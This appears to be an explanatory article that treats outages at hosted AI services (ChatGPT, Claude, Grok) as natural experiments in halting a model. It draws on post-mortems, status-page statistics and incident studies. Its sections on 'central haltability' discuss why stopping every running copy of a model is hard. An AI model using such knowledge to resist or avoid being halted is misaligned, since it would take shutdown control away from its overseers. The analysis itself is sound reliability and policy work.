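# Major outages of AI services as natural experiments in halting a model

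## What an AI service outage is and why it resembles a shutdown

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are hosted models, meaning a company runs each one on its own or rented computers and users reach it over the internet. When part of this system breaks, the model stops answering for many people at once, usually without warning. On the morning of 3 September 2026, some people could not get into ChatGPT. Cursor, a coding tool that relies on models from several developers, also failed, and its makers blamed trouble at Claude and Grok, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

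These failures looked much the same to users, but the companies reported different causes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, attributed its failure to a routing error, a mistake in how requests travel to the machines that handle them. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported only an infrastructure issue. No public information had confirmed a common cause by the next day, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). A request passes through several layers between a person and a model, and what an outage stops depends on which layer fails.

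### The layers of a hosted model

The outermost layer is the web page or phone app where a person types, together with the login. If the login fails, people are locked out of a model that may be running normally. Something close to this happened at Anthropic on 29 September 2026. After a first wave of errors, existing conversations mostly worked again, but many users could not sign in, start a new chat or upload a file. Anthropic's running log of the incident, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), includes the advice "If you're signed in, please don't sign out."

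The app layer also contains features that people may mistake for the model itself, such as saved chats, voice mode and the tools for opening files. In mid-November 2026 one user of ChatGPT Work, a mode for tasks like creating and editing documents, reported that the chatbot answered messages normally but could not read or create a simple file. International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* relayed this report from a single forum post, though the user saw the same fault on a relative's account. On 1 December OpenAI's usage dashboards for customers failed for about 46 minutes while requests to the models went through, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*. The longest recent disruption at OpenAI, more than a day and a half in October, hit ChatGPT on phones, with failed logins and chats that would not load, so even a long outage does not necessarily mean that a model stopped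 running.

Companies that build on a model mostly use its API (application programming interface) rather than the app. An API failure therefore breaks products whose users may not know they contain a model. The app and the API can fail separately. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Down* noted at the time that OpenAI's status page listed its APIs as operational while ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex were failing on 3 September. During a Codex outage later that month, OpenAI told users that they could restore their access by logging in with an API key, the credential a developer's software normally uses, according to a notice preserved in Prismix's *Issues with Codex* (2026).

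Early outage notices are an unreliable guide to which layer of a service has failed. OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting logins, sign-ups, and ChatGPT features* (2026) records that on 11 November the company first announced an outage of logins, sign-ups and some ChatGPT features, then added API errors to the notice seven minutes later.

Routing software picks the machine that will handle each request. If it fails completely, working servers get no requests, and if it fails partly, requests reach the wrong servers, as happened at Anthropic in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to machines set up for much longer inputs. Users still got answers, though worse ones, so this was not an outage. The case does show how far one fault reaches, because Anthropic offers the same models through its own API and through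 cloud copies on Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In the worst hour, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own API. The peak was 0.18% on Bedrock, and the share stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and inference servers are the machines that do it. A large model does not fit on one chip, so Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more. If these servers fail, no output comes back, however the request arrived. A failure may still affect only some models or chips, since a company runs many models and often uses several kinds of chip. On 3 September most Claude models returned to their usual error rates while some of the more advanced ones kept failing, International Business Times reported. An earlier fault, again one of quality, was narrower still. A wrong setting on one type of chip behind Anthropic's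 own API occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, but the cloud copies were unaffected.

Operators group servers into clusters. Each cluster has a data plane, which does the work users request, including inference, and a control plane, which handles administration such as starting programs and tracking where they run. In principle, the data plane can keep working for a while if the control plane fails, but it may depend on the control plane more than the designers wanted. In the December 2024 outage of all OpenAI's services, servers needed the control plane to look up one another's addresses, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

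All of this equipment sits in a data centre, which supplies power, cooling and network connections. If the whole site fails, all the programs running there stop, whoever owns them, while copies at other sites keep running. The Memphis failure took Grok down for three and a half hours, and SpaceXAI also apologised to unnamed "compute partners". Anthropic leases computing power from SpaceXAI, and Claude's errors began at about the same time, but Anthropic had not said whether the two were connected when Engadget published *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Grok's API has separate eastern and western regions in the United States, and both had disruptions that morning. If the Memphis failure caused both, having separate regions did little to protect the API against the loss of that one site.

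The lowest layer of an AI service is the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Inference servers load copies of this file into the memory of their chips. A crash clears the memory but not the stored file, so a restart brings back the same model. Recovery times are consistent with this, since services returned within minutes or hours, far too quickly for anyone to have retrained a large model. A company that serves one model on three kinds of chip and through two cloud companies must also have working copies of its weights in several places.

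### Outage and halt

Companies rate the severity of an outage separately for each product. Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update* reported that when Claude's users had trouble logging in on 13 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard showed a major outage for the Claude.ai website, partial outages for its coding tool and its developer console, and "degraded performance" for Claude Cowork. These labels describe how likely a person is to reach a product, not the state of the model behind it.

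An outage is an unintended period in which a service is unavailable to most of its users (a major outage) or to some of them (a partial outage). In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code and related products made Claude seem forgetful or less capable, while the API worked as before, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This was not an outage, because users could still use the model.

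A halt is a deliberate stop of a model, meant to last until someone decides to end it. The worldwide suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a halt. For the first hour, a user who gets an error may be unable to tell a halt from an outage, and this resemblance makes outages worth studying. Halts and outages differ in three respects.

An outage is unplanned, and its timing and reach depend on what failed. It may therefore take down products that a deliberate halt would have left running, and it may not reach every copy of the model that a halt would need to stop.

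Everyone involved in an outage is also trying to end it. In December 2024 OpenAI engineers pursued three repairs in parallel, and Anthropic's advice not to sign out was meant to preserve the access users still had. During a halt, the operator instead has to keep the model off, possibly for weeks, while customers ask for it back. Users probably behave differently too. Someone who expects the service to return within hours can wait, so they don't find out whether they could manage a month without it.

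An outage leaves the model's weights in place, ready for the next restart. A halt may also leave them in place, but it then lasts only as long as everyone with a copy refrains from running it, a problem nobody has to solve during an outage.

### Why an outage can serve as an experiment

A researcher who wants to know how much a chatbot matters to programmers will be misled by comparing those who use one with those who do not, because the two groups probably already differ in skill, employer and type of work. Taking the chatbot away from a random half of its users would be better. A researcher can do that with volunteers, but not with all ChatGPT users.

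A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that removes something from people for reasons unrelated to the outcome being measured. Many outages come close. They begin without warning, so nobody has hurried to finish a task or lined up a replacement beforehand. A routing error at OpenAI is also unrelated to what a particular programmer was writing at the time. The researcher can compare the same people's work before, during and after the failure, or compare their work with that of people using a service that stayed up.

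The argument is weakest when heavy demand causes the failure. If a service fails because unusually many students are using it the night before an exam, they lose it when they need it most, and their work that night would have been unusual anyway. The outage is then related to what its users were doing. Researchers need a credible account of the cause to rule this out, and companies do not always give one promptly. OpenAI attributed the December 2024 failure to an internal change, the sort of cause researchers would hope for. International Business Times reported that OpenAI had given no cause for the errors of 1 December 2026 while they were under way.

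Other services can fail during an AI outage. Claude had two outages on 13 November, and a global failure of Microsoft 365 was disrupting Outlook and Teams that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*. If an office got little done that Friday, losing email may have slowed it more than losing Claude. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble on 3 September, so that day is better evidence about losing several assistants together than about losing any one of them.

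A partial outage cuts off only some users, and it can be hard to tell which ones. On 29 September, people already signed in to Claude could mostly continue their conversations, and regular users are presumably more likely to be signed in than occasional ones. Public complaint counts don't reliably show who lost access. When OpenAI's usage dashboards failed, Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of faults, logged a rise in problems, but more than 80% of those reports concerned ChatGPT, which was not part of the incident. A study that used these counts to identify who had lost the model would have picked the wrong people. Records of actual requests would be much better, where researchers can get them.

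### The two questions

Switching off a dangerous AI model works only if its operators can stop every copy and the people who rely on it will tolerate its absence. People often propose such a shutdown in reply to warnings that advanced AI could do serious harm.

Central haltability is the degree to which one actor, acting from one place, can stop every running copy of a model and keep it stopped. A halt can be partial because people can reach or run a model in several ways. If a developer closes its login, people can no longer sign in, but software with an API key may keep working. Closing the API as well may leave copies in the cloud running, and the developer cannot remotely erase weights that someone else already holds. A login failure is therefore weak evidence of central haltability. A fault that takes down all of a company's products at once is more informative, but it shows only that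 the service can fail from one place, not that someone could deliberately stop it from there.

The other question is whether users could cope with the stop. Dependence is how much worse off users are without a model, given the substitutes they can reach in the time available. The time matters because a company that could move to a rival's model within a month may have no substitute within the hour, particularly if the rivals are failing too. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to International Business Times, and the same lost hour will have harmed them to very different degrees. A student can often write the paragraph unaided, while a firm that uses the API to answer its customers may have no staff left to take their calls.

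## How one fault can stop an AI service everywhere

OpenAI runs hundreds of clusters around the world, so losing one should do little more than reduce its capacity. The whole service fails only when something the clusters share goes wrong, such as a setting that engineers apply to every machine, the system that checks logins, or a network that belongs to another company. Operators sometimes explain such failures in a post-mortem, a written account of the cause and the repair. One of the most detailed is OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), about the outage of 11 December 2024, which hit ChatGPT, the API and the video generator Sora at the same time.

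### The outage of 11 December 2024

OpenAI manages its clusters with Kubernetes, a widely used program that assigns software to machines, called nodes, and restarts it after a crash. Engineers and automated tools change a cluster by sending requests to its control plane's API servers, which are separate from the API that OpenAI sells to customers.

The trouble began when OpenAI, trying to make its service more reliable, installed a new telemetry service, a program to collect measurements of its control planes. Its configuration made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and each request took more work to answer as the cluster grew. *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) describes how telemetry programs can do this. Kubernetes does not index its records by node, so when a program requests a list of what is running on its own machine, the control plane may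 have to list everything in the cluster and then discard most of the list. If the work per request rises in proportion to the number of nodes, and every node sends one request, the total load rises with the square of that number, so a cluster ten times as large has to bear a hundred times the load.

OpenAI's engineers tested the telemetry service on a staging (test) cluster the day before the outage and saw nothing wrong, because the overload appeared only in clusters above a certain size. They had also checked how much memory and processor time it would use, but not how much load it would put on the API servers.

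An overloaded control plane need not have stopped ChatGPT, since the data plane, where the models run, can mostly operate without it. But programs in a cluster find one another through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, and at OpenAI these lookups depended on the control plane. Each node temporarily stored, or cached, recent answers. The cached addresses still worked after the control plane failed, so users noticed nothing at first. The rollout continued because OpenAI's checks tracked the health of its services but did too little to monitor the clusters underneath. As the cached addresses expired over the next 20 minutes, the nodes sent many more lookups to the DNS servers, which put more load on the control plane.

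OpenAI's timeline for that afternoon, in Pacific time, was as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 pm | Engineers merge the change and automated deployment starts |
| 2:51 to 3:20 pm | The deployment system applies the change to all clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts reach engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Engineers identify the cause; customers begin to see minor problems |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers start moving traffic away from affected clusters |
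| 3:40 pm | Greatest impact on customers |
| 4:36 pm | First cluster recovers |
| 5:36 and 5:45 pm | The API, then ChatGPT, substantially recover |
| 7:01 pm | ChatGPT and Sora fully recover |
| 7:38 pm | All clusters recover, and with them the last models on the API |

Elsewhere in the post-mortem, OpenAI puts the deployment at 3:12 pm. The earlier start time of 2:51 pm fits better with a fault that stayed hidden for about 20 minutes, since the alerts came 22 minutes later. The alerts came too late to contain the damage. The rollout continued for seven minutes after the first alert, and for four minutes after engineers knew the cause.

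### The lockout

At 3:16 pm the engineers knew which program they had to remove, but they couldn't send the instruction to remove it because the fault had overloaded the control plane that had to receive it. The first cluster came back only 80 minutes later.

The engineers tried three ways around this at once. They made the clusters smaller, so that fewer nodes were sending resource-intensive requests. They cut off network access to the administrative API, which blocked new requests and gave the API servers time to recover. They also added API server capacity, so the servers could work through the waiting requests and accept the fix. OpenAI credits the combination and does not say which measure helped most.

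Some clusters stayed down even after engineers got the controls back. Engineers moved traffic to healthy clusters where they could. In some of the others, many services were starting at once and hit resource limits as they all tried to download what they needed, so staff had to intervene manually. The last cluster recovered three hours after the first. OpenAI promised better caching and limits on the rate of requests during a restart, and regular exercises in which engineers quickly replace an entire cluster.

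A smaller failure six months later shows how much the lockout delayed recovery. On 24 June 2025 a wrong routing rule sent a large share of the API's chat traffic to the wrong servers, and most of those requests failed. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) records that engineers removed the rule and service returned after 13 minutes. OpenAI's staff found the cause within minutes in both cases, but in June they also had the access they needed to delete it.

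An AI service can be unavailable to users while its programs are still running. When OpenAI's service went down in December 2024, its engineers could not give ordinary instructions to many of their own clusters. Programs on the nodes had lost one another's addresses, but many were probably still running, some with a model loaded and ready, though OpenAI does not report on this. An engineer who wanted to shut down one of those programs by the usual method would have had to go through the same overloaded control plane. The engineers could still shrink clusters and block network connections, which are cruder measures, but they had mainly lost the fine control needed for a repair.

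OpenAI said it would build "break-glass" access, an emergency route to the API servers that works under any load. Kubernetes already has a feature that might have helped, API Priority and Fairness, which lets some requests go ahead of others. In a blog post on the outage, the engineer Ahmet wrote that his team uses it to rank requests from automated programs below those from administrators. He did not know whether OpenAI used it or whether it would have withstood this load. He considered the telemetry rollout only the trigger, and the link between DNS and the control plane the deeper problem. OpenAI seems to agree, because it also promised to separate the data plane from the control plane so that its products could keep running without the latter.

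The difficulty of that separation depends on how DNS failed. Mauskop, who works for the hosting company Render, disputes one detail of OpenAI's explanation. DNS servers need the control plane when they start up, he writes, but once running they can answer from memory. Render learned this in January 2022, when the control plane of a cluster in Frankfurt became overloaded. At first only new deployments and scheduled jobs failed. Then staff rebooted the control plane's machines, which also ran the DNS servers. The DNS servers could not restart without the control plane, so requests to programs that had been working began to fail.

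Render moved its DNS servers to other machines. In May 2024 a telemetry service overloaded several of Render's control planes at once, much as happened to OpenAI seven months later, and this time the customers' programs kept running. If OpenAI's DNS servers were set up as Render's had been before the move, a few lines of configuration might have made its outage much milder. Mauskop has no inside knowledge of OpenAI's setup and presents this as a guess, but the second Render incident is good evidence that a control plane can fail without stopping the services.

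### The outage of 10 June 2025

OpenAI's outage of June 2025 began in its inference servers. At 11:36 pm Pacific time on 9 June, a daily automatic update to the operating system restarted the program that manages these servers' network connections. It conflicted with a networking tool that OpenAI had installed, which deleted the servers' routes, the entries that determine where a machine sends its data. A server without routes can't receive a request or return an answer, even if its chips work. OpenAI lost contact with "a significant number" of these servers.

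Error rates stayed near 5% for about two hours while OpenAI spread the work over the remaining servers. Between 2 am and 8 am, they peaked at about 35% on ChatGPT and 25% on the API. OpenAI does not explain the rise, but growing European demand on reduced capacity is a plausible reason, since it was already mid-morning in London. Roughly two in three ChatGPT requests still succeeded at the worst point, so the outage was partial, although the press called it massive.

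Accounts of the outage's length differ widely. OpenAI declared full recovery at 3 pm on 10 June, 15 hours and 24 minutes after the start, though the service was close to normal by 8 am. Hicks, in *ITOps Lessons From Outages at Google Cloud and OpenAI*, also puts the outage at a little over 15 hours. Manraj (2025), in *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It*, says that ChatGPT was down for 34 hours, but also quotes a software executive who says 10. The article gives no source for the 34-hour figure, which is almost certainly wrong.

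Hicks works for ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services from outside, and his observations support OpenAI's account of the cause. ChatGPT's pages took longer to load while the network paths to them worked normally, which suggested a fault inside OpenAI's systems. The outage also began late in the evening in California and lasted far longer than a surge in demand usually does, so heavy demand is an unlikely cause. This makes the outage more useful as a natural experiment.

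Engineers repaired the servers by re-imaging them, which means wiping the operating system and installing it again. This was slow, and OpenAI blamed the lack of emergency tools for quickly reconnecting servers. After the December outage, it had promised emergency access to overloaded control planes. The June problem was in individual servers that had dropped off the network, so OpenAI may have kept its promise and still lacked the tool it needed.

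### Faults at suppliers

Sometimes the operator can't repair a fault because the broken part belongs to another company. On 26 December 2024, a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre cut OpenAI off from its databases. More than 90% of requests failed on ChatGPT, Sora and several parts of the API, including real-time speech and image generation. The API for text completions was unaffected, according to OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* (2024), so at least some language models were still producing output. ChatGPT, which needs databases for much besides the model's answer, took seven hours and forty minutes to recover fully.

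OpenAI had copies of the databases in other parts of the world, but only the cloud provider's staff could switch a whole region over to them, and they had to do it manually. They switched some databases, but service fully recovered only after the provider had restored the region. OpenAI did not name the provider, but The Daily Ittefaq reported that Microsoft had disclosed a power problem at a North American data centre. OpenAI later planned to add a layer of its own software between its products and the databases so that it could make the switch itself.

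Google Cloud, which rents computing and software to other companies, failed across the world on 12 June 2025. A Google program called Service Control checks customers' requests against policies, such as limits on how much each customer may use. Google had released new code for it on 29 May, one region at a time. The fault did not show up during the staged release because the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change. On 12 June somebody made such a change, and the new policy contained blank fields. Google's database copied the policy worldwide within seconds, according to the company's incident report, which Willison (2025) excerpts. In each region the program tried to use data that did not exist, crashed, restarted and crashed again, as ThousandEyes (2025) explains.

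The permission check in front of Google's services failed. BTW Media lists several AI services among those affected, and reports that work Google's systems were already set up to do held up better than work that needed a new decision. When such a check fails, a model behind it may still be able to run but receive no requests. Hicks observed most of the disruption between about 18:00 and 20:40 UTC, while Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's notices, gives seven hours and 27 minutes from start to final resolution.

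The failure also reached companies that were not Google's customers. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, kept some of its central data on storage that apparently relied on Google Cloud. Hicks reports that just over 90% of requests to this storage system failed. Many Cloudflare products used it to look up settings and check who was logged in. One was Workers AI, which customers use to run AI models, so the fault at Google could have disrupted those customers' models.

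Cloudflare's network failed on 18 November 2025 after engineers changed the permissions on a database, which then wrote duplicate entries into a file used to recognise bots. The file doubled in size, according to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025). Cloudflare's systems sent it to every machine on the network, where it exceeded the software's size limit and caused a crash, according to a passage from the post-mortem quoted by Willison (2025). ThousandEyes (2025) found that connections to Cloudflare still worked and that the errors came from Cloudflare's servers.

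For about three hours that morning, many people could not open ChatGPT's website. OpenAI (2025) blamed a faulty configuration at a networking provider it did not name, but this was almost certainly Cloudflare, whose own failure closely matches the outage in time. ChatGPT's phone apps and the API kept working, so people locked out of the website could still use the same model on a phone. Of these outages, this is the clearest case in which inference never stopped.

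An infrastructure provider's protective systems can also prolong an outage. On 23 July 2026, one provider's software extended routine network maintenance to more devices than planned and removed routes into and out of one region. OpenAI began moving traffic elsewhere about an hour after the errors started (OpenAI, 2026), and the provider restored the connections by late morning. Then the provider's automatic defence against floods of malicious traffic switched on in other regions and dropped legitimate requests. OpenAI had to arrange with the provider to lift it, and the last services recovered in the afternoon, nearly seven hours after the outage began.

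### Causes reported in 2026

OpenAI published at least seven post-mortems for outages between February and August 2026, including the one on 23 July. Most describe a settings change that stopped requests from reaching the models. On 14 July, a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity, and OpenAI reversed it after about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). On 19 August, two incompatible configurations in the login system locked people out for half an hour, according to OpenAI (2026). Some people already signed in also had trouble, because the same system verifies requests during a conversation.

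The ChatGPT outage on 3 February lasted longer because of how users and their software reacted to it. Logins began to fail after a configuration change introduced a type of data that a critical program was not built to handle. Users' apps kept retrying, which put load on the systems that OpenAI needed to distribute the corrected settings (OpenAI, 2026). Most regions recovered in under an hour, but one took nearly three. Users on the free and Go plans were hit hardest at the peak, so anyone who treats the outage as an experiment in losing ChatGPT has to account for users on more expensive plans being less likely to lose access.

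One fault can look like several. On 2 June a faulty configuration made an internal program keep opening connections to a system shared by many products, until that system had no capacity left. ChatGPT's users could not log in or hold conversations. Codex rejected requests as if customers had used up their allowance, because the system that counts requests had failed. Some API customers waited longer for an answer to begin, and OpenAI (2026) traced that delay to a step before the model started running. A user could have mistaken these symptoms for a broken login, a billing limit and a slow model.

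Only the outage of 4 March clearly reduced inference capacity. OpenAI uses automated systems to divide its computing power among models, and a safety mechanism called a circuit breaker had paused part of that work. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, all the queued changes ran together and took several inference engines out of service at once. OpenAI (2026) put the disruption at about 30 minutes, and engineers ended it by reassigning capacity by hand. As in some clusters in December 2024, the damage came when a system restarted.

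Anthropic has published fewer causes than OpenAI. Its post-mortem for 26 and 27 March 2026, preserved by Pingoru (2026), attributes errors in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a slowdown in the internal network connecting the parts of the system that serves the models. Engineers fixed it by moving the work to healthy equipment. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a notice from 16 February, is more typical. Staff announced that they had identified the problem 31 minutes after they began investigating, but they never described it in the notice. The evidence on why hosted models fail therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which may not be typical.

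OpenAI does not blame heavy demand for starting an outage in any of its seven post-mortems, but the timing does not look entirely random. Four of the seven outages began between noon and 5 pm in California, when engineers there are at work and presumably making changes. Researchers studying such an outage should compare it with the same hours on other days. Otherwise, they may mistake the ordinary difference between afternoon and night for an effect of losing the model.

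The outage of 25 July began at 2 am, when an incompatible configuration cut an internal service off from user data. This broke logins and other functions in ChatGPT, the API and Codex. Engineers restored the previous version, and the service was working again within an hour. They also tried to block the bad configuration from being deployed again, but a bug in the deployment system kept the block from working properly. About an hour and a half later, an automated deployment reinstalled the configuration, and the same products failed for another 34 minutes. OpenAI repeated the rollback, this time with a working block, and later fixed the bug (OpenAI, 2026).

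## How far outages spread and how long they last

Companies publish post-mortems for only a few of their failures, usually the bad ones. Most incidents leave only short notices on a status page, a company's public log of its own faults. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected the notices that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published by the end of August 2024. Only about 6% of the reports included a post-mortem.

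The study covers eight services. Four belong to OpenAI: ChatGPT, the API, the image generator DALL·E and the Playground, a web page where developers try out models. Three belong to Anthropic: Claude, its API and its developer console. The eighth is Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate historical and fictional characters. The data end before the earliest outage in the previous section, so they are a historical baseline.

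### How long an incident stays open

Status pages follow a common sequence of notices. A company posts "investigating" when it starts looking for a fault, "identified" when it has found the fault, "monitoring" when it has applied a fix and is checking that it holds, and "resolved" when it considers the incident over. Time to resolve runs from the first notice to the last. For ChatGPT's outage of 10 April 2024, it was three hours. Engineers took two hours and 43 minutes to find the cause, ten minutes to fix it and seven to check the fix. On average, they took 39 minutes to identify a fault in ChatGPT.

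| Service | Median time to resolve | Mean time to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.32 hours | 3.64 hours |
| OpenAI's API | 1.23 hours | 2.56 hours |
| Claude | 0.93 hours | 3.16 hours |
| Anthropic's API | 0.77 hours | 2.81 hours |

The means are two to four times the medians because a few incidents stayed open for a very long time. At each of the three companies, more than 90% of incidents ended within 10 hours, and 6 to 8% lasted over a day. At OpenAI and Anthropic, fewer than 2% lasted 10 to 24 hours.

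That gap suggests that the longest incidents are mostly small faults that nobody hurried to fix. OpenAI rated 193 of its 365 incidents as minor or as having no impact. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that at Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, low-severity incidents took longer to fix than serious ones because engineers often left them until later. An incident notice that stays open for a day is therefore weak evidence that anyone went a day without the model.

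Even for a serious failure, time to resolve only roughly matches how long users went without service. The measurement starts late, because users notice a fault before the company posts anything. On 10 April 2024, complaints about ChatGPT began to climb almost half an hour before the first notice. The measurement also ends late, because staff keep an incident open while they check the repair. Checking took up 68% of the time to resolve for ChatGPT and 55% for Claude.

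These two errors partly cancel out, but not predictably. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) describes a Claude outage on 28 April 2026 that affected users for 78 minutes, with notices spanning 94 minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) gives 65 minutes of errors for an earlier failure, with notices spanning only 58 minutes. In about 12% of the reports that Chu and colleagues analysed, the company posted nothing until the incident was over, so the notices cannot be used to measure its duration.

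### Availability

Companies also publish a calendar showing how many minutes of major and partial outage each service had on each day. They use it to calculate availability, and by a common convention they count a partial outage at 30% of its length. If M is the number of minutes of major outage in a day and P the number of minutes of partial outage, then

Availability = (1 − (M + 0.3 × P) / 1,440) × 100%

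where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day.

OpenAI's outage of December 2024, in which a new program overloaded the control planes, lasted 262 minutes from the first customer problems to the recovery of the last models on the API. If all of that time counts as a major outage, the API's availability for the day was 1 − 262/1,440, or 81.8%. If it all counts as a partial outage, which is weighted at 30%, availability was 94.5%. The API had largely recovered after 140 minutes, and counting those as major and the other 122 as partial gives 87.7%. A company can therefore change the figure substantially by choosing when an outage stops being major. The 30% weight is also crude, because it is the same whether a partial outage cuts off 2% of users or 40%.

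By this measure, Chu and colleagues calculated an average availability of 99.66% for ChatGPT between February 2023 and August 2024, and 99.84% for Claude from July 2023. ChatGPT had no recorded outage on 89% of days. On its worst day, availability was 77%, equivalent to five and a half hours of major outage.

The calendar also complicates the comparison between the two chatbots. Claude's incidents had the shorter median time to resolve, but on days with an outage, Claude's outages lasted 104 minutes on average and ChatGPT's lasted 82. Nearly all of Claude's outages were partial. The published totals imply that Claude had less than two hours of major outage in almost 14 months, compared with about 28 hours for ChatGPT in 18 and a half months, so Claude's early record contains very little that resembles a complete stop.

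### The record in 2026

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that, by the companies' own figures, ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4% in the 90 days up to early September 2026. It converts these figures to just under eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT and a little over 13 for Claude. ChatGPT was about as reliable as it had been two years earlier, while Claude's downtime had nearly quadrupled, from 0.16% to 0.6% of the time, although the companies may not calculate availability exactly as Chu and colleagues did.

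The APIs had higher uptime than the chatbots, at 99.94% for OpenAI and 99.5% for Anthropic. The difference was large for OpenAI, whose API lost about an hour and 20 minutes in 90 days, a sixth of what ChatGPT lost. Software that calls OpenAI's models directly therefore had much steadier service than people using ChatGPT.

Anthropic may still count partial outages at less than their full length. If it does, and if all of these outages were partial, 13 hours of downtime would correspond to about 43 hours in which some users had trouble with Claude.

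OpenAI's figure for Codex, 100% availability over the 90 days, is harder to believe, because Codex failed on 25 July and again on 3 September, when OpenAI's own notice listed four Codex components. Presumably OpenAI classed these failures as less serious than an outage. A status page can show 100% availability even if many people could not use the product one morning.

OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July, 19 in August and five in the first three days of September. That is nearly one a day, compared with about two a week in the period Chu and colleagues studied. OpenAI now has more products that can fail, and it may log smaller faults than it used to, so the rise does not show that its models stop more often.

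The count also combines very different events. OpenAI's entries for the rest of the year include a long outage on phones in October, login failures on 11 November, and broken usage dashboards on 1 December, when the models kept responding. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how often users lose access to a model, and an even worse measure of how often a model stops running.

### How much of a company fails at once

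OpenAI's API had an outage on 31 (49%) of the 63 days when ChatGPT had one. Anthropic's three services failed together more often. When one of them had an outage, the chance of an outage in any other on the same day was over 80%. For example, Claude failed on 24 of the 25 days when Anthropic's API did. Failures on the same day may have separate causes, but coincidence is very unlikely to explain so close a match.

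Chu and colleagues print the formula for these probabilities as P(A|B) = P(A∩B) / (P(A) × P(B)), but the denominator should be P(B) alone. The probability that A fails on a day when B fails is P(A∩B) / P(B), or the number of shared outage days divided by the number of B's outage days. The figures are right, since 31 divided by 63 is 49%.

Another of their results needs correcting. Using the affected services listed in each incident report, they calculate that 72% of Anthropic's incidents hit all three of its services, while only 8% of OpenAI's hit all four. But their counts add up to 234 incidents at Anthropic, which had published only 141 reports. Every count for a pair of services is even, and every count for a group of three is divisible by three. They almost certainly counted each incident once for every service it affected, which inflates the share of the widest incidents. When each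 incident is counted once, 56 of Anthropic's 104 (54%) hit all three services and 9 of OpenAI's 335 (under 3%) hit all four. This widens the relative gap between the companies, though some of it may come from Anthropic listing all its services out of caution.

Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker isolation at Anthropic, meaning that its services shared more parts that could fail. They suggest that the companies' different cloud suppliers may play a role, but they had only the public notices as evidence.

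Microsoft's engineers have better records. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents on one of the company's platforms for running models between April and June 2025. About 96% of them affected a single endpoint, the network address where customers send requests to a particular model deployment. However, the sample contains no incidents from Microsoft's two most severe categories, which would presumably include a failure of the whole platform.

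These narrow faults took far longer to fix than the incidents on public status pages. OpenAI and Anthropic resolved roughly three quarters of theirs within three hours. Microsoft's engineers dealt with three quarters of incidents within about 32 hours in April and 49 in May. The figures are not quite comparable, because Microsoft measures from when the fault begins, while the status pages measure from when somebody posts a notice. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the long repairs to fixes that needed new code or settings, which engineers have to test first. A company can also take longer to fix one endpoint if customers can use another, whereas it puts all its engineers on an outage that locks everybody out. Long outages and wide outages may therefore be largely separate groups.

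The causes in the Microsoft data also differ from those in OpenAI's post-mortems, most of which describe requests that never reached a model. About 60% of Microsoft's incidents were failures in the inference engine, the program that loads and runs a model. Requests timed out, or the servers ran short of memory or computing capacity. Infrastructure problems such as faulty machines caused about 20% of incidents, and wrong model settings caused 16%. Public post-mortems probably underrepresent inference failures, because a failure in one model's servers is rarely big enough to need a public explanation.

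Chen and colleagues found a more even mix of causes among serious incidents in a broader set of Microsoft's AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. Infrastructure caused 27%, configuration 25%, code bugs 22%, customer misuse 14% and operator mistakes 13%. Engineers rarely repaired the code on the spot. About a fifth of the incidents cleared up by themselves, and in another 15% staff went back to an earlier version.

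AI incidents took about 70% longer to fix than incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services, although Chen and colleagues don't report the actual hours. One reason may be that automatic monitoring was less mature for AI services. Customers or staff reported 38% of the AI incidents, compared with 14% of the others. In the later sample, automatic systems caught 74% of incidents before a customer complained, so detection may have improved, but that sample covers a different platform and only serious incidents.

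### Whether rival services fail together

Chu and colleagues report no correlation between outages at different companies and suggest using one company's service as a backup for another's. If one company's fault never spread to another, people who lost ChatGPT could still use Claude. However, Chu and colleagues don't publish a statistical test of their finding, and one pair of services gives some reason to doubt it.

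ChatGPT had outages on seven of Claude's 29 outage days (24%), compared with 11% of days over its whole record. ChatGPT seems to have been about twice as likely as usual to fail on a day when Claude did.

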